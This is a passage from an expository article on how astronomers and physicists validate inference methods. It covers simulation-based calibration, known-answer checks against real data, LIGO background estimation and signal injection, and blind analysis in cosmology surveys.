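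RoPE (robust posterior estimation) extends this idea to faults more complicated than an offset. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference Through Data-Driven Calibration*, start from a small set of real observations whose true parameters someone has measured. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains the procedure:

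1. Train the summary and posterior networks on simulations in the usual way.
2. Run the simulator at the known parameter values of each calibration case, and adjust the summary network so that the real and simulated versions have similar summaries.
3. Match a batch of new real observations to fresh simulations. A technique called optimal transport finds the matching with the least total distance between summaries, and allows each observation to be shared among several simulations.
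4. For each observation, average the posteriors of its matched simulations, giving closer matches more weight.

The averaging in the last step widens the posterior to reflect uncertainty about the matches. Wehenkel and colleagues report that RoPE gave informative posteriors with accurate coverage on four synthetic problems and two real ones. However, *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* found that RoPE's posteriors can be too flat and too close to the prior. That paper and *MA-SBI* (2026) both propose rival methods. *MA-SBI* measures how well a classifier can distinguish RoPE's posterior from the correct one. A perfect method would score 0.5, equivalent to guessing. RoPE scored 0.90 with 12 new observations to match and still scored 0.86 with 200.

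The need for known answers is a bigger obstacle. Ntampaka and colleagues point out that cosmologists have no second universe with known parameters on which to calibrate a network. Cosmologists could adjust the network until it gave the accepted value of Ωm, but then its output would no longer be a measurement.

### Learning an error model

O'Callaghan's team dispenses with known answers and learns how the simulator is wrong from a large number of real observations. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, add an error term to the simulator's output:

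observed data = simulated data + error, with error ~ N(0, Σ)

Training adjusts the covariance Σ, which describes the size and shape of the error, until the simulator with added errors best accounts for the real data. In one version, Σ can depend on θ. The posterior network then learns from simulations that include the error.

The researchers tried this on faulty simulators of tumour growth, an epidemic, a pendulum and starlight, using 10,000 artificial observations for each in place of real ones. They scored coverage on a scale where 0 is correct and about −0.5 means the intervals almost never contain the true value. Ordinary posterior estimation scored between −0.45 and −0.29. The version with a flexible Σ scored between 0.00 and 0.19, so its posteriors were sometimes too wide but not overconfident. A method with a fixed error model did well on two problems but scored −0.49 on starlight.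 The learned model needs more training than ordinary posterior estimation, works poorly with fewer than about 100 observations, and gives slightly wide posteriors when the simulator is correct.

The choice of error model matters because this one is always centred on zero. If it were applied to the thousands of objects whose readings are all 0.3 too high, it would learn an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each posterior would be wide enough to contain the true value, but the estimates would still be about 0.27 too high on average. O'Callaghan and colleagues note that researchers could include an offset in the error model. They would then face the same ambiguity as in domain adaptation, since the data cannot show whether the offset comes from the instrument or the objects.

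Few of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, list many that lack one and prove that their own method limits the influence of outliers by giving extreme data values less weight. This would help with an instrument that occasionally malfunctions, but not with one that shifts every reading by 0.3, because none of its readings would look extreme.

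### Simulators that share an error

Simulators may be wrong in the same way, and any test that compares them would not detect it. Pierre and colleagues' selection would keep a coefficient that is wrong by the same amount in both simulators, and their first two test sets use the same gravity simulations.

The CAMELS suites are less independent than you might expect from their number. Nagamine and colleagues note that IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid use similarly structured rules for winds, and that their developers tuned them to match much the same observations of nearby galaxies. Two of the three programs are also based on the same older program. Tuning can make simulators agree on the observations they were tuned to, but they may still differ elsewhere or all be wrong about something nobody has measured.

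One response is to build simulators that differ on purpose, as the CROCODILE team did. In smaller clumps of dark matter, galaxies in CROCODILE and IllustrisTNG turn gas into stars with efficiencies within 10% of each other, despite the simulators' different rules. In the largest clumps, CROCODILE's galaxies are up to 2.5 times as efficient. Feedback in IllustrisTNG also weakens the clustering of matter by up to 27% at small scales, compared with a few percent in CROCODILE. Agreement between such different simulators is better evidence than agreement between similar ones, but they still share a theory of gravity and a basic cosmological model. Their differences therefore show roughly how large the errors could be, but don't set an upper limit.

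### Correcting away a discovery

Correcting an analysis to remove differences between simulations and observations may also remove evidence of new physics. In 1998, for example, a flexible nuisance parameter for dimming by dust could have absorbed much of the supernova evidence for dark energy. Domain adaptation could have done the same by training a network to ignore whatever made real supernovae differ from simulated ones.

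In the 100-measurement example, a signal could disappear if the 0.3 were a real physical effect but the researcher included it as a possible instrument offset with a standard deviation of 0.3. The analysis would estimate this offset at 0.07 ± 0.29, so nothing would suggest a discovery. Jang and colleagues' safeguard would not help, because it preserves information only about parameters already in the simulator.

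Defenders of these methods can answer that an uncorrected analysis is no safer. A network applied to data outside its training range usually returns a wrong value for a familiar parameter, as in the CROCODILE test, rather than revealing new physics. An explicit error model at least records the correction. O'Callaghan and colleagues recommend inspecting that correction, and checking new simulated data against the observations, to see whether the correction or θ has absorbed a discrepancy.

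This answer works better for some repairs than for others. Researchers can see how large a nuisance parameter has become and list the coefficients they have discarded, but a flexible transformation such as η provides no comparable record. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to identify which part of the simulator needs improvement, and say that their method is no substitute for better simulations. Casas (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the SimBIG-II Forward Model*, explains that detailed gravity simulations quickly come to require too much computation as surveys get larger, so the project's next version combines faster, approximate ones with an emulator.

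### When to investigate a discrepancy

Researchers can reasonably absorb a discrepancy when they know its cause and have measured its size separately. For example, if laboratory tests show that an instrument is noisier than the simulator assumed, they can add the extra noise to the simulator without hiding anything. Discarding small scales is also defensible when the quantity of interest can be measured well from large scales, as long as nobody claims to have tested physics at small scales.

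Researchers have more reason to investigate a discrepancy when correcting for it changes the main result. If an estimate moves by more than its stated uncertainty, the conclusion depends on what the correction removed, and readers need to know what that was. Investigation is also more warranted if a nuisance parameter ends up far from the value that separate measurements suggest, or if the discrepancy appears at large scales, where the simulator should be most reliable. Patterns are another reason to look further, because an error that grows with distance or appears in only one instrument gives researchers something to test, as the change with frequency did for BICEP2's signal.

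Researchers can also test whether a correction would hide the effect they are looking for. They can simulate a universe that contains the effect, treat the simulation as the observed data, and run the entire analysis on it, including training any transformation or error model. If the effect disappears, failing to find it in the real data is not evidence that it is absent.

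## Using real data whose answer is known

Real data make a harder test than simulations, if researchers know the right answer. They can sometimes learn the answer by observing an object again, constructing data that cannot contain a real signal, or adding a signal of their own. These methods suit searches for objects and events, but not measurements of quantities such as the fraction of the universe that is matter.

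### Looking again

Kruk, García Martín and colleagues (*Hubble Asteroid Hunter*, 2022) searched 37,323 archived Hubble Space Telescope images for the short curved trails that asteroids leave as they cross the field of view. To get training examples, they cut images into quarters and showed the quarters to 11,482 volunteers. Ten volunteers judged each quarter, and majorities agreed on 1,488 trails.

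The network also learned from examples of cosmic rays, satellites and arcs of distorted galaxy light, because training on asteroids alone had led to many false alarms. On held-out examples it found 58% of the asteroid trails, and 74% of its detections were correct. Kruk and colleagues then ran it on the whole collection, including images the volunteers had not seen. It detected 2,041 trails, of which 997 were new, bringing the combined total to 2,487. Three of the researchers looked at all 2,487 and accepted 1,790, or 72%. Most of the rejected trails were cosmic rays. The researchers then set aside special cases, such as images Hubble had taken of solar system objects on purpose, which left 1,701 trails.

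Known orbits provide stronger ground truth here than inspection by eye, because the network learned from human labels and people may share its mistakes. Astronomers can calculate where a catalogued asteroid was when Hubble took the picture. The researchers compared the trails with 22,748 catalogued objects up to 900 arcseconds away, and 670 trails matched an object to within three arcseconds. If the objects had been scattered at random, we would expect fewer than one match that close.

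The other 1,031 trails match nothing in the catalogue. On average they are less than a quarter as bright as the matched trails, and Kruk and colleagues think they are probably undiscovered asteroids. That is plausible, since catalogues miss more faint objects than bright ones. But the 670 matches are only limited evidence for it, because faint trails are also the hardest to tell from artefacts.

### Planets that turned out to be stars

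Searches for planets around other stars have a similar problem. NASA's TESS satellite looks for transits, the small dips in a star's brightness when a planet passes in front of it. *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (2026) describes a program that finds dips, uses classifiers trained on simulations to separate planets from false positives, and then calculates how likely each candidate is to be a planet. The search validated 118 planets for the first time, 31 of them previously undetected, and left more than 2,000 other promising candidates unvalidated.

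Those figures measure validation, not confirmation. A planet counts as validated when its calculated probability of being a false positive falls below a threshold, even if nobody has observed it again. To confirm it, astronomers usually measure how strongly it pulls on its star, which gives its mass. *Machine Learning for Exoplanet Discovery* (2025) notes that astronomers make follow-up observations of only some of the stars. Any confirmation rate therefore describes only the candidates they chose to follow up. If they observed the 100 brightest of 2,000 candidates and confirmed 90, the 90% rate would be weak evidence about the 1,900 fainter ones.

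Some validated planets have failed this test. *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars* (2017) explains how one group of errors arose. The original validation used a statistical procedure, not machine learning, but it depended on the same kind of calculation. The depth of a dip gives only the ratio of the two sizes:

depth = (radius of the orbiting object / radius of the star)²

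A 1% dip in a star's brightness means that the orbiting object has a tenth of the star's radius, which for a star like the Sun is about the size of Jupiter. If the star is actually 1.5 times as large, so is the object. Astronomers had poor measurements of the three host stars, so they underestimated the sizes of the orbiting objects and the probability that they were not planets. Better size estimates would not always have been enough to rule out a planet, because one of the objects has 0.89 times Jupiter's radius, which is normal for a planet, but 99 times Jupiter's mass, which makes it a star.

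*275 Candidates and 149 Validated Planets Orbiting Bright Stars* (2018) counts six validated planets that later work had shown to be false. Two of them would have failed a simple check, because the dip in starlight got deeper when astronomers included light from a wider area, which suggests that a neighbouring star caused it. The paper validates a planet only if its false-positive probability is below 0.1%, so if those probabilities are right, its 149 planets should include fewer than 0.15 false ones on average. Follow-up observations can show whether the probabilities are right, since recalculating them from the same stellar measurements would repeat any error.

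A later catalogue can take the place of a new observation. *Refutation of K2-256b and Rejection of 130 Unconfirmed Transiting Planet Candidates* (2023) matched planet candidates with pairs of stars identified by Gaia, a European satellite that measures the positions and motions of stars. One of the matched candidates, K2-256b, had previously been validated as a planet. The work began after hobbyists who add new planets to Celestia, an astronomy program, noticed that some TESS candidates coincided with pairs of stars known to eclipse each other.

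### Eight radio signals

In *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars*, Ma, Ng and colleagues (2023) looked for radio signals from alien technology. They searched for narrowband signals that drift in frequency, as those from a transmitter on a moving planet would. Human technology causes interference at the same frequencies, so the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia pointed alternately at each star and away from it. A signal from the star should appear only when the telescope points at it, while local interference usually appears in both positions.

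Nobody has a recording of an alien transmitter, so Ma and colleagues trained their network on artificial signals added to real recordings. In a test where half the samples contained such a signal, 99.3% of its detections were correct. On the actual recordings it flagged 2.9 million signals. The researchers discarded the frequencies with the most radio interference and everything below 90% confidence, which left 20,515 signals. They inspected these by eye and kept eight, from five stars. In May 2022 they observed those stars again with the same equipment, ran the same network and looked at all 72 events it flagged, none of which resembled the original eight.

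The excellent test score is consistent with this outcome because real signals are so rare. The score implies false alarms in about 0.7% of samples without a signal. The search covered 115 million overlapping pieces of data, so that rate would produce about 800,000 false alarms. The real recordings were also harder than the test data. If nearly all of the 2.9 million detections were interference, the false-alarm rate was about 2.5%.

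Ma and colleagues concluded that the eight signals were not persistent, but drew no firm conclusion about their cause. Failing to see something again is strong evidence against a discovery only if the discovery implies that it should still be there. Astronomers can use orbits to predict when an asteroid should reappear or a planet should next cross its star, but a transmitter may have been switched off.

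### Shifting the clock

Radio astronomers can point a telescope away from a star to find out what interference looks like on its own. Nothing shields a detector from gravitational waves, so gravitational-wave astronomers need another way to find out how often noise imitates a signal.

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has detectors at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and takes at most 10 milliseconds to pass from one to the other. Bursts of local noise have no reason to arrive together, but sometimes do so by accident. *GW150914* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team measured the rate of such accidents for the first gravitational wave ever detected:

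1. Search each detector's record separately for moments that resemble a merger of black holes or neutron stars, and note their times and strengths.
2. Pair up moments that fit the same predicted waveform and lie within 15 milliseconds of each other. These pairs are the candidates.
3. Shift all the times from one detector by 0.1 seconds and form pairs again. No gravitational wave could take that long to cross between the sites, so the new pairs are accidents.
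4. Repeat with shifts of 0.2 seconds, 0.3 seconds and so on, and count the accidental pairs that are at least as strong as the candidate.

The team had 16 days of usable data from both detectors, or about 1.4 million seconds. This allows nearly 14 million different shifts, each of which provides another 16 days of artificial data. The total is roughly 600,000 years, close to the published figure of 608,000.

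No accidental pair in those 608,000 years was as strong as GW150914. The search had sorted its candidates into three classes, because noise is more easily mistaken for some waveforms than for others, and each class added a separate chance of a false alarm. The discovery paper, *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016), therefore divides the 608,000 years by three and reports that noise would produce such an event less than once in 203,000 years.

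The probability of a false alarm during the search itself is

F = 1 − exp(−T × (1 + n) / T_b)

where T is the length of the search, T_b the length of the artificial background, and n the number of background events at least as strong as the candidate. With 16 days, 608,000 years and n = 0, F is 7 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying by three for the classes gives 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 5.1 sigma. The 1 in the formula keeps F above zero when n is zero, so the result is an upper limit that depends on how much background the team could make. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) used three times as much data and lowered the limit for the same event to once in about 1.7 million years.

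The same method led the team not to claim a detection for a weaker candidate the following month. Noise would produce an event that strong about once every 2.3 years, so the chance of a false alarm during the search was 2%.

LIGO also ran a generic search for any short burst that appears in both detectors. The results show how much the classes matter.

| Search | Artificial background | Classes | Background events as strong as GW150914 | False-alarm rate |
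|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted waveforms | 608,000 years | 3 | 0 | Less than 1 in 203,000 years |
| Generic, with a separate class for rising frequency | 67,400 years | 3 | 0 | Less than 1 in 22,500 years |
| Generic, without that class | 67,400 years | 2 | 4 | 1 in 8,400 years |

Unlike most noise bursts, mergers produce a signal that rises in frequency, so putting events with rising frequency in their own class removes much of the competing noise. Researchers must choose the classes beforehand, because they could otherwise make a favourite event look exceptional by defining a class to fit it.

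Time shifts rely on the noise in the two detectors being independent. If a magnetic disturbance struck both sites at once, shifting the data would separate the two signals it produced, and the original event would look far too strong to be an accident. The LIGO team therefore checked its seismometers, magnetometers and other sensors, and found that disturbances during the second around GW150914 could explain at most 6% of the signal's strength.

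The 608,000 years also come from rearranging 16 days of real data. A type of noise burst that occurs once a year would have only about a 4% chance of appearing in those 16 days, and if it didn't appear, shifting the data would not add it.

### Searches that learn

Time shifts are useful for machine learning because they do not depend on how a search reaches its scores. If a network gives a candidate a 99.9% probability of being a merger, researchers do not have to trust that number. They can run the network on shifted data and count how often noise scores at least as high. That frequency, say once a month, is the false-alarm rate.

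The difficulty is computing time. A conventional search shifts only its lists of times, which is quick. A network that takes both detectors' records as a single input has to process the data again for every shift. To match the background for GW150914, a network that ran a thousand times faster than real time would need about 600 years on one machine.

Conventional searches use matched filtering, which compares the data with many predicted waveforms, about 250,000 for GW150914. If the noise followed a steady bell curve and the waveform were known, no other method could detect the signal more reliably. A neural network can therefore improve on matched filtering mainly by being faster or handling noise that does not follow a bell curve better. Grosso and colleagues describe neural networks in this field as a way to speed up matched filtering so that other telescopes get alerts quickly.

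In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) tested GstLAL, a program that combines the two approaches. It finds candidates by matched filtering, then ranks them using what it has learned from the data about how signals and noise differ. They ran it on LIGO data from 2005 to 2010 and compared it with the search LIGO used at the time, which ranked candidates by a hand-tuned formula. At the threshold where signals start to be lost in the noise, the two searches were about equally sensitive. At a stricter threshold of one false alarm in 7,000 years, GstLAL's detection rate was about 55 times higher.

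That figure is less reliable than it looks because the older program's sensitivity at the strict threshold comes from a single artificial signal. The programs also differ in other ways, so the improvement isn't all due to learning.

Astronomers usually remove stretches of data with known instrumental problems before a search, but Fong and colleagues observe that programs like GstLAL have done better with most of those stretches left in. They suspect that removing the most obvious noise bursts takes away examples that these programs need to learn from.

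GstLAL generates artificial candidates from its learned model of the noise, so it does not need time shifts and can assess an event that only one detector recorded. But it can extrapolate false-alarm rates far beyond the data. The strongest event in the old recordings had an estimated rate of less than once in a billion years, based on 914 days of observation. Fong and colleagues compare the predicted and observed numbers of weak candidates, which tests the model well for common noise but poorly for the rarest kinds.

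### Planting signals

Time-shifted data measure false alarms but not missed signals. To measure missed signals, researchers inject artificial signals into real data and count how many the search finds. They can add the signals to the recorded data or, at LIGO, move the detector's mirrors as a gravitational wave would.

Suppose that a search finds 950 of 1,000 strong injected signals and 200 of 1,000 faint ones. Both rates are well measured, since chance affects the second by only about 1.3 percentage points. If the search then finds 40 real events, the estimated total depends on the proportion of strong and faint events in nature, which the injections cannot determine. If the two kinds were equally common, the search would find 57.5% of all events, which implies a total of about 70. If only one in ten were strong, it would find 27.5%, and the total would be about 145.

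Injections also let a search that finds nothing set an upper limit on the rate of events. Let V be the volume of space within which the search would detect an event, T the observing time and R the true rate of events per unit of volume and time. The expected number of detections is R × V × T, and the probability of none is exp(−R × V × T). This probability falls to 10% when R × V × T is 2.3, so a search with no detections rules out rates above 2.3/(V × T) with 90% confidence. Fong and colleagues give a limit of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per cubic megaparsec per year from the original LIGO searches for merging neutron stars.

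The volume depends on the detector's calibration, which injections into recorded data do not test. If the detector reads 10% too high, astronomers will misjudge distances by about 10% and volumes by about 30%. The instrument from the 100-measurement example, which reads 0.3 too high, has the same problem. Adding 0.5 to every recorded reading would move the estimate from 0.792 to 1.287, so the analysis would recover nearly all of the added amount (0.495) without revealing the 0.3 offset.

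### The Big Dog

LIGO and Virgo, its partner detector in Italy, have used injection to test people as well as software. According to LIGO, the analysts agreed before the 2009–2010 observing run that a few colleagues could secretly add signals to the data. These colleagues might add none, and a sealed envelope would hold the answer.

On 16 September 2010 the software picked up a strong candidate within about a minute. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists named it the Big Dog. They asked astronomers to look for an afterglow with other telescopes, and preliminary results showed none. After months of work they estimated that noise would produce such an event once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a committee reviewed it, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish.

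On 14 March 2011, the researchers opened the envelope and learned that the signal was a fake, deliberately injected into the data.

The scientists had detected the planted signal correctly but misidentified its source. They had favoured two black holes, whereas the signal represented a neutron star and a black hole in a different part of the sky. The injection software caused the error by using an outdated waveform and giving the signal the wrong sign in one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both faults, they recovered the right values. The mistaken waveform had not prevented detection but had made the measurements wrong, so a successful detection test is not evidence that an analysis measures its sources correctly.

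One planted signal reveals little about how many a search misses, since a search that found only half of such signals would still pass half the time. The exercise mattered more as a test of judgement. In a talk archived by LIGO (2017), a participant said it made the collaboration agree for the first time on what evidence it would require for a discovery. The possibility of a fake also gave every scientist a reason to doubt the signal, whatever they had believed beforehand.

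Fong and colleagues later found another fake signal that nobody remembered. The event, recorded at Livingston on 5 June 2007 with a false-alarm rate of less than once in a billion years, looked like a merger of two neutron stars. It was not on any public list of injections, but Fong and colleagues found the same waveform in the recorded commands to the detector's mirrors. GstLAL's result was correct in that noise did not cause the event, but a false-alarm rate cannot identify what did. Two other strong candidates in the old data have no matching mirror commands, and Fong and colleagues leave them unexplained.

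### Signals nobody planted

Injections show how well a search finds the kinds of signal researchers choose to inject. Ma and colleagues' network recognized about 70% of artificial signals at a drift rate of 8 hertz per second, the edge of its training range, but only 35% at 10. The team did not test the network on signals that come and go during an observation, so nobody knows how many of those it would miss.

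In its account of the Big Dog, LIGO warned that the first real detection might look nothing like the rehearsal. It could be a burst from an exploding star, a steady tone from a spinning neutron star, or something nobody had anticipated. The first real detection, GW150914, came from a merger, as in the rehearsal. But the generic search, which uses no predicted waveform, found it first, within three minutes.

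Generic searches depend less on what researchers expect, but they let in more noise, as the four background events in the table show. They also rely on assumptions about the signal. LIGO's generic search looked for bursts of up to a few seconds, at frequencies below 1,000 hertz, with a consistent shape in both detectors. Researchers can explore those limits by injecting stranger signals, but only ones they have thought of. Follow-up and time shifts cannot reveal signals that the search misses, because both start from a candidate that the search has found.

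## Hiding the answer until the method is fixed

Injections and time shifts test a search, but a measurement also depends on many decisions by researchers, such as which data to discard, which corrections to apply and when to stop looking for mistakes. If they can see the result while deciding, they may unintentionally steer it towards the value they expect. A blind analysis hides the result until the method is fixed.

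Suppose an earlier experiment in the 100-measurement example had found θ = 0.50. A researcher whose readings average 0.80 would suspect the instrument, check it and discover that it reads 0.3 too high. If the earlier experiment had found 0.80, the result would not be surprising, so the researcher would probably publish it without checking the instrument and miss the same fault.

### How expectations get into results

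*Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) gives the speed of light as the classic case. Four measurements from the 1930s were all about 17 kilometres per second too low. A later study of those experiments suggested that an investigator looks for errors "until he gets a result close to the accepted value" and then stops.

Klein and Roodman also compared decades of measurements of four particle properties with the average published before each measurement and with the modern value. For each comparison, they added up the squared differences in units of the stated uncertainties. The total should be about 83 if the measurements scatter around the right value. It was 131 for the earlier averages and 250 for the modern values, so the measurements were closer to what physicists believed at the time than to the modern value. This doesn't prove bias, because Klein and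 Roodman chose the four properties themselves, and experiments that share a technique can share an error.

Having many options can be enough to produce a false result. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of reporting one. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. Researchers may not realize that they are running 20 tests. Five ways of cleaning the data and four ways of defining the sample make 20 versions of one analysis. These versions share data and tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of a false positive is below 64%, but it is still above 5%.

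Small biases can also add up to a false discovery. In an example from Klein and Roodman, an experiment starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten selection rules in turn. Each rule should keep 90% of the events that reach it, leaving about 872 at the end, give or take 30. If the physicists tune the rules while watching the result, and each rule keeps 1% more events than it should, about 963 remain, which looks like a three-sigma discovery. Klein and Roodman add that a 1% bias per rule is not easy to reach in practice without hard work or an initial fluctuation.

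Frank Dunnington guarded against this in 1932, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation required the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked a machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and did not learn its true value until he had finished the rest of the work. Particle physicists began using blind analysis around 1990, and cosmologists began in 2006 with a study of supernovae. In 2015, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the Nobel-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter called for much wider use of the method in an essay described by Stanford News (2015).

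Symmetry's *the facts and nothing but the facts* reports that blind analyses are harder to design and take longer, and that some scientists resent spending time on fake data. But Klein and Roodman write that, in the experiments they reviewed, the only delay came from analysts checking their work more carefully before unblinding.

### Ways to hide a result, and how they leak

Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, give three requirements for a disguise. It must be able to move a result into or out of agreement with the researchers' expectations, so that they can't tell whether the real data agree. It must also leave intact the tests that would reveal errors in the data, and it must be practical.

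The simplest disguise is a secret offset. Klein and Roodman describe how KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, programmed its software to report

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

with a computer choosing the sign and C at random. C was typically dozens of times larger than the uncertainty the physicists were aiming for. The random sign concealed whether a correction had moved the answer up or down, although the team had to remove it early to study some of the uncertainties. They removed C a week before announcing the result.

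An offset is easy to defeat by accident. Muir and colleagues point out that someone may run the program without the blinding code, or plot a theoretical curve over the data and recognize which parameters it belongs to. Researchers sometimes use an offset because they have no better option. *Cosmological Constraints from Cluster Abundances, Weak Lensing, and Galaxy Clustering* (2025), a Dark Energy Survey study of galaxy clusters, used data that an earlier analysis had already unblinded. The team could hide only the parameter values, which they shifted by up to five standard deviations, and their rules still allowed them to plot the real data with the best-fitting curve.

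Muir and colleagues prefer to alter the summary statistics before anyone estimates parameters from them. They choose a known reference model Θ_ref and a secret shift ΔΘ, use theory to predict each summary statistic dᵢ with and without the shift, and add the difference to the measured value:

disguised dᵢ = measured dᵢ + dᵢ(Θ_ref + ΔΘ) − dᵢ(Θ_ref)

All the statistics then move together, as they would in a universe with different parameters. The match is exact only if the truth is close to the reference model or the statistics respond linearly to the parameters. Suppose there are two statistics, one equal to θ and the other to θ², with a reference value of 0.5 and a secret shift of 0.1. The method adds 0.10 to the first and 0.6² − 0.5² = 0.11 to the second. If the true θ is 0.5, the disguised values are 0.60 and 0.36, which agree because 0.60² = 0.36. If the true θ is 0.8, they are 0.90 and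 0.75. The second should be 0.90² = 0.81, so the disguise makes good data look faulty. In tests on simulated Dark Energy Survey data, Muir and colleagues found that this effect was small.

Later teams have made the disguise harder to undo. For *KiDS-Legacy* (2026), an analysis of lensing patterns among triplets of points, the software read the true statistics once and immediately encrypted them, and someone outside the core team held the key. The analysts worked with several shifted versions, including one with a shift of zero, so they were analysing the real data without knowing it. *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025) relied partly on its small team, which made it unlikely that anyone would accidentally compare the disguised data with the Dark Energy Survey's.

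A disguise can start even earlier, in the catalogue of galaxies. *Blind Observers of the Sky* (2020) introduced a method for surveys that measure redshifts, and the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona adapted it. Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme*, explain how it works:

1. Generate 1,000 pairs of values for two numbers that describe dark energy, and pick one pair at random without revealing it.
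2. Convert each galaxy's redshift to a distance using the secret values, then convert the distance back to a redshift using the standard ones.
3. Move each galaxy slightly along the line of sight, depending on how crowded its surroundings are, to imitate a different rate of cosmic growth.
4. Give the galaxies weights that imitate a secret value of f_NL, the parameter for the irregularities of the early universe.

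The team limited the change in the distance scales to 3%, so a much larger departure from the standard model would have been visible even in the altered data. The second step also shifts all galaxies at a given redshift by the same amount, so a researcher could probably work out the shift by comparing the altered redshifts with another survey's values for the same galaxies.

To disguise its catalogues, the Dark Energy Survey multiplied each galaxy's measured shape by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), the paper on the catalogues, reports that two separate programs mistakenly calibrated the shapes after this step instead of before it. Calibration is meant to remove exactly this kind of error, so it removed most of the disguise. The team noticed only after freezing the catalogues.

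The Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS) gives its analysts three catalogues, only one of which is real. In *KiDS-Legacy* (2025), the false ones shifted S8, the clumpiness measure that lensing constrains best, by up to two standard deviations. The real catalogue was equally likely to give the highest, middle or lowest value. The team analysed all three and wrote up the results for each, leaving only the discussion and conclusions until after unblinding. The blinding also made errors harder to find, because comparing galaxy shapes with those in older catalogues, a good way to spot local faults, could have shown which catalogue was real.

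KiDS has had other leaks. According to *KiDS-1000 catalogue* (2020), one co-author could not avoid learning which catalogue was real while calculating a correction. For *KiDS+VIKING-450* (2018), the team had already unblinded the galaxy shapes in an earlier project, so they disguised the galaxies' distances instead. Researchers on a separate survey, Hyper Suprime-Cam, worried that their teams would share information. *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023) describes a second, encrypted layer of blinding that made each team's catalogues different.

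Particle physicists searching for a rare process often hide part of the data from themselves. The E791 experiment looked for a forbidden decay of the kaon. Its physicists marked the range of masses and momenta where such decays would appear, hid the events there, and tuned their selection rules on events outside it. When they looked inside the range, they found no events, so they published an upper limit on how often the decay occurs. This method requires knowing where the signal would be. A physicist told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare decay in which everyone concentrated on reducing the background, because an earlier experiment had suggested that the signal would be tiny. The signal was about a hundred times stronger than expected, and they could have seen it on the first day. Cosmologists can rarely use this method, because their data have no separate region that contains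 the signal.

### From written criteria to a result

The Dark Energy Survey's final lensing and clustering analysis went through three levels of blinding. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) measured the shapes of 140 million galaxies and the positions of 9 million nearer ones. They used the correlations between shapes, between positions, and between shapes and positions.

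First, they rescaled the galaxy shapes by a secret factor until the catalogue had passed its tests. One test was that the measured lensing distortions should not depend on how the telescope blurs images. Next, they used Muir and colleagues' method to disguise the correlations until they had settled every choice of measurement and model. Finally, they ran the full analysis on the real correlations but hid the parameter values.

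To pass this last level, the data had to fit the model and the three sets of correlations had to agree with one another. Each test used a posterior predictive check to produce a number between 0 and 1, which had to exceed 0.01. The team had exempted one comparison in advance because it gave tiny values even for simulated data with nothing wrong. They also checked whether any nuisance parameter had moved far from its independently calibrated value.

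Four of the other 11 tests failed.

| Test | All data | After removing one distance slice |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to all three sets of correlations | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| The same, allowing a different form of dark energy | 0.007 | 0.060 |
| Shape–position correlations against the other two sets | 0.000 | 0.053 |
| Shape correlations against the other two sets | 0.004 | 0.049 |

A nuisance parameter suggested that the problem lay in the second of the distance slices into which the team had sorted the nearer galaxies. The data seemed to fit better if these galaxies were at different distances from those the calibration gave. Tripling the allowed range of the relevant parameters raised the first figure only to 0.01 and required distances that conflicted with the calibration by more than five sigma. Using a different description of the distance errors gave 0.007. After reviewing most of the software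 and running the blind analysis three times, the team still could not explain the problem. They removed the slice, and when the analysis passed the tests, they unblinded the results.

They found S8 = 0.789 ± 0.012 and a matter share of 0.333, with an uncertainty of about 0.025. This S8 is 2.6 sigma from the value that measurements of the microwave background imply, but the disagreement is 1.8 sigma when all the parameters are compared together.

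Removing awkward data can steer a result, so it matters that the team removed the slice without knowing which way the result would move. When they put it back after unblinding, the matter share and σ8 moved by about 0.4 standard deviations, and S8 barely changed. After submitting the paper, they also found that parallel copies of the program had used different fixed values for some nuisance terms. The error shifted the estimates by less than 0.02 standard deviations, so they left the published numbers alone and explained it in a footnote. In a secondary version of the analysis, with a more flexible model of how galaxies trace matter, one test still had a poor score of 0.004 after they had removed the slice. The paper reports that version's result as well.

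Strict criteria could also hide a discovery. Muir and colleagues note that consistency tests assume a set of possible models. In 1998, comparing near and far supernovae under a model without dark energy would have shown a mismatch, which a team with strict criteria might have treated as a fault in the data. In the Dark Energy Survey's case, allowing a different form of dark energy did not repair the fit, which makes that simple physical explanation less likely but does not rule out all others.

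### Changing the method after unblinding

Teams disagree about what they may do once they have seen the answer. *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023), the survey's paper on clustering and lensing, records the team's decision to publish whatever the outcome, without changing the method afterward. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2020), a study of galaxy clusters, the team promised to report the result it got immediately after unblinding and to describe any later analysis in a separate section. Klein and Roodman are more permissive and would let a team correct a mistake it finds after unblinding, provided the paper says what changed.

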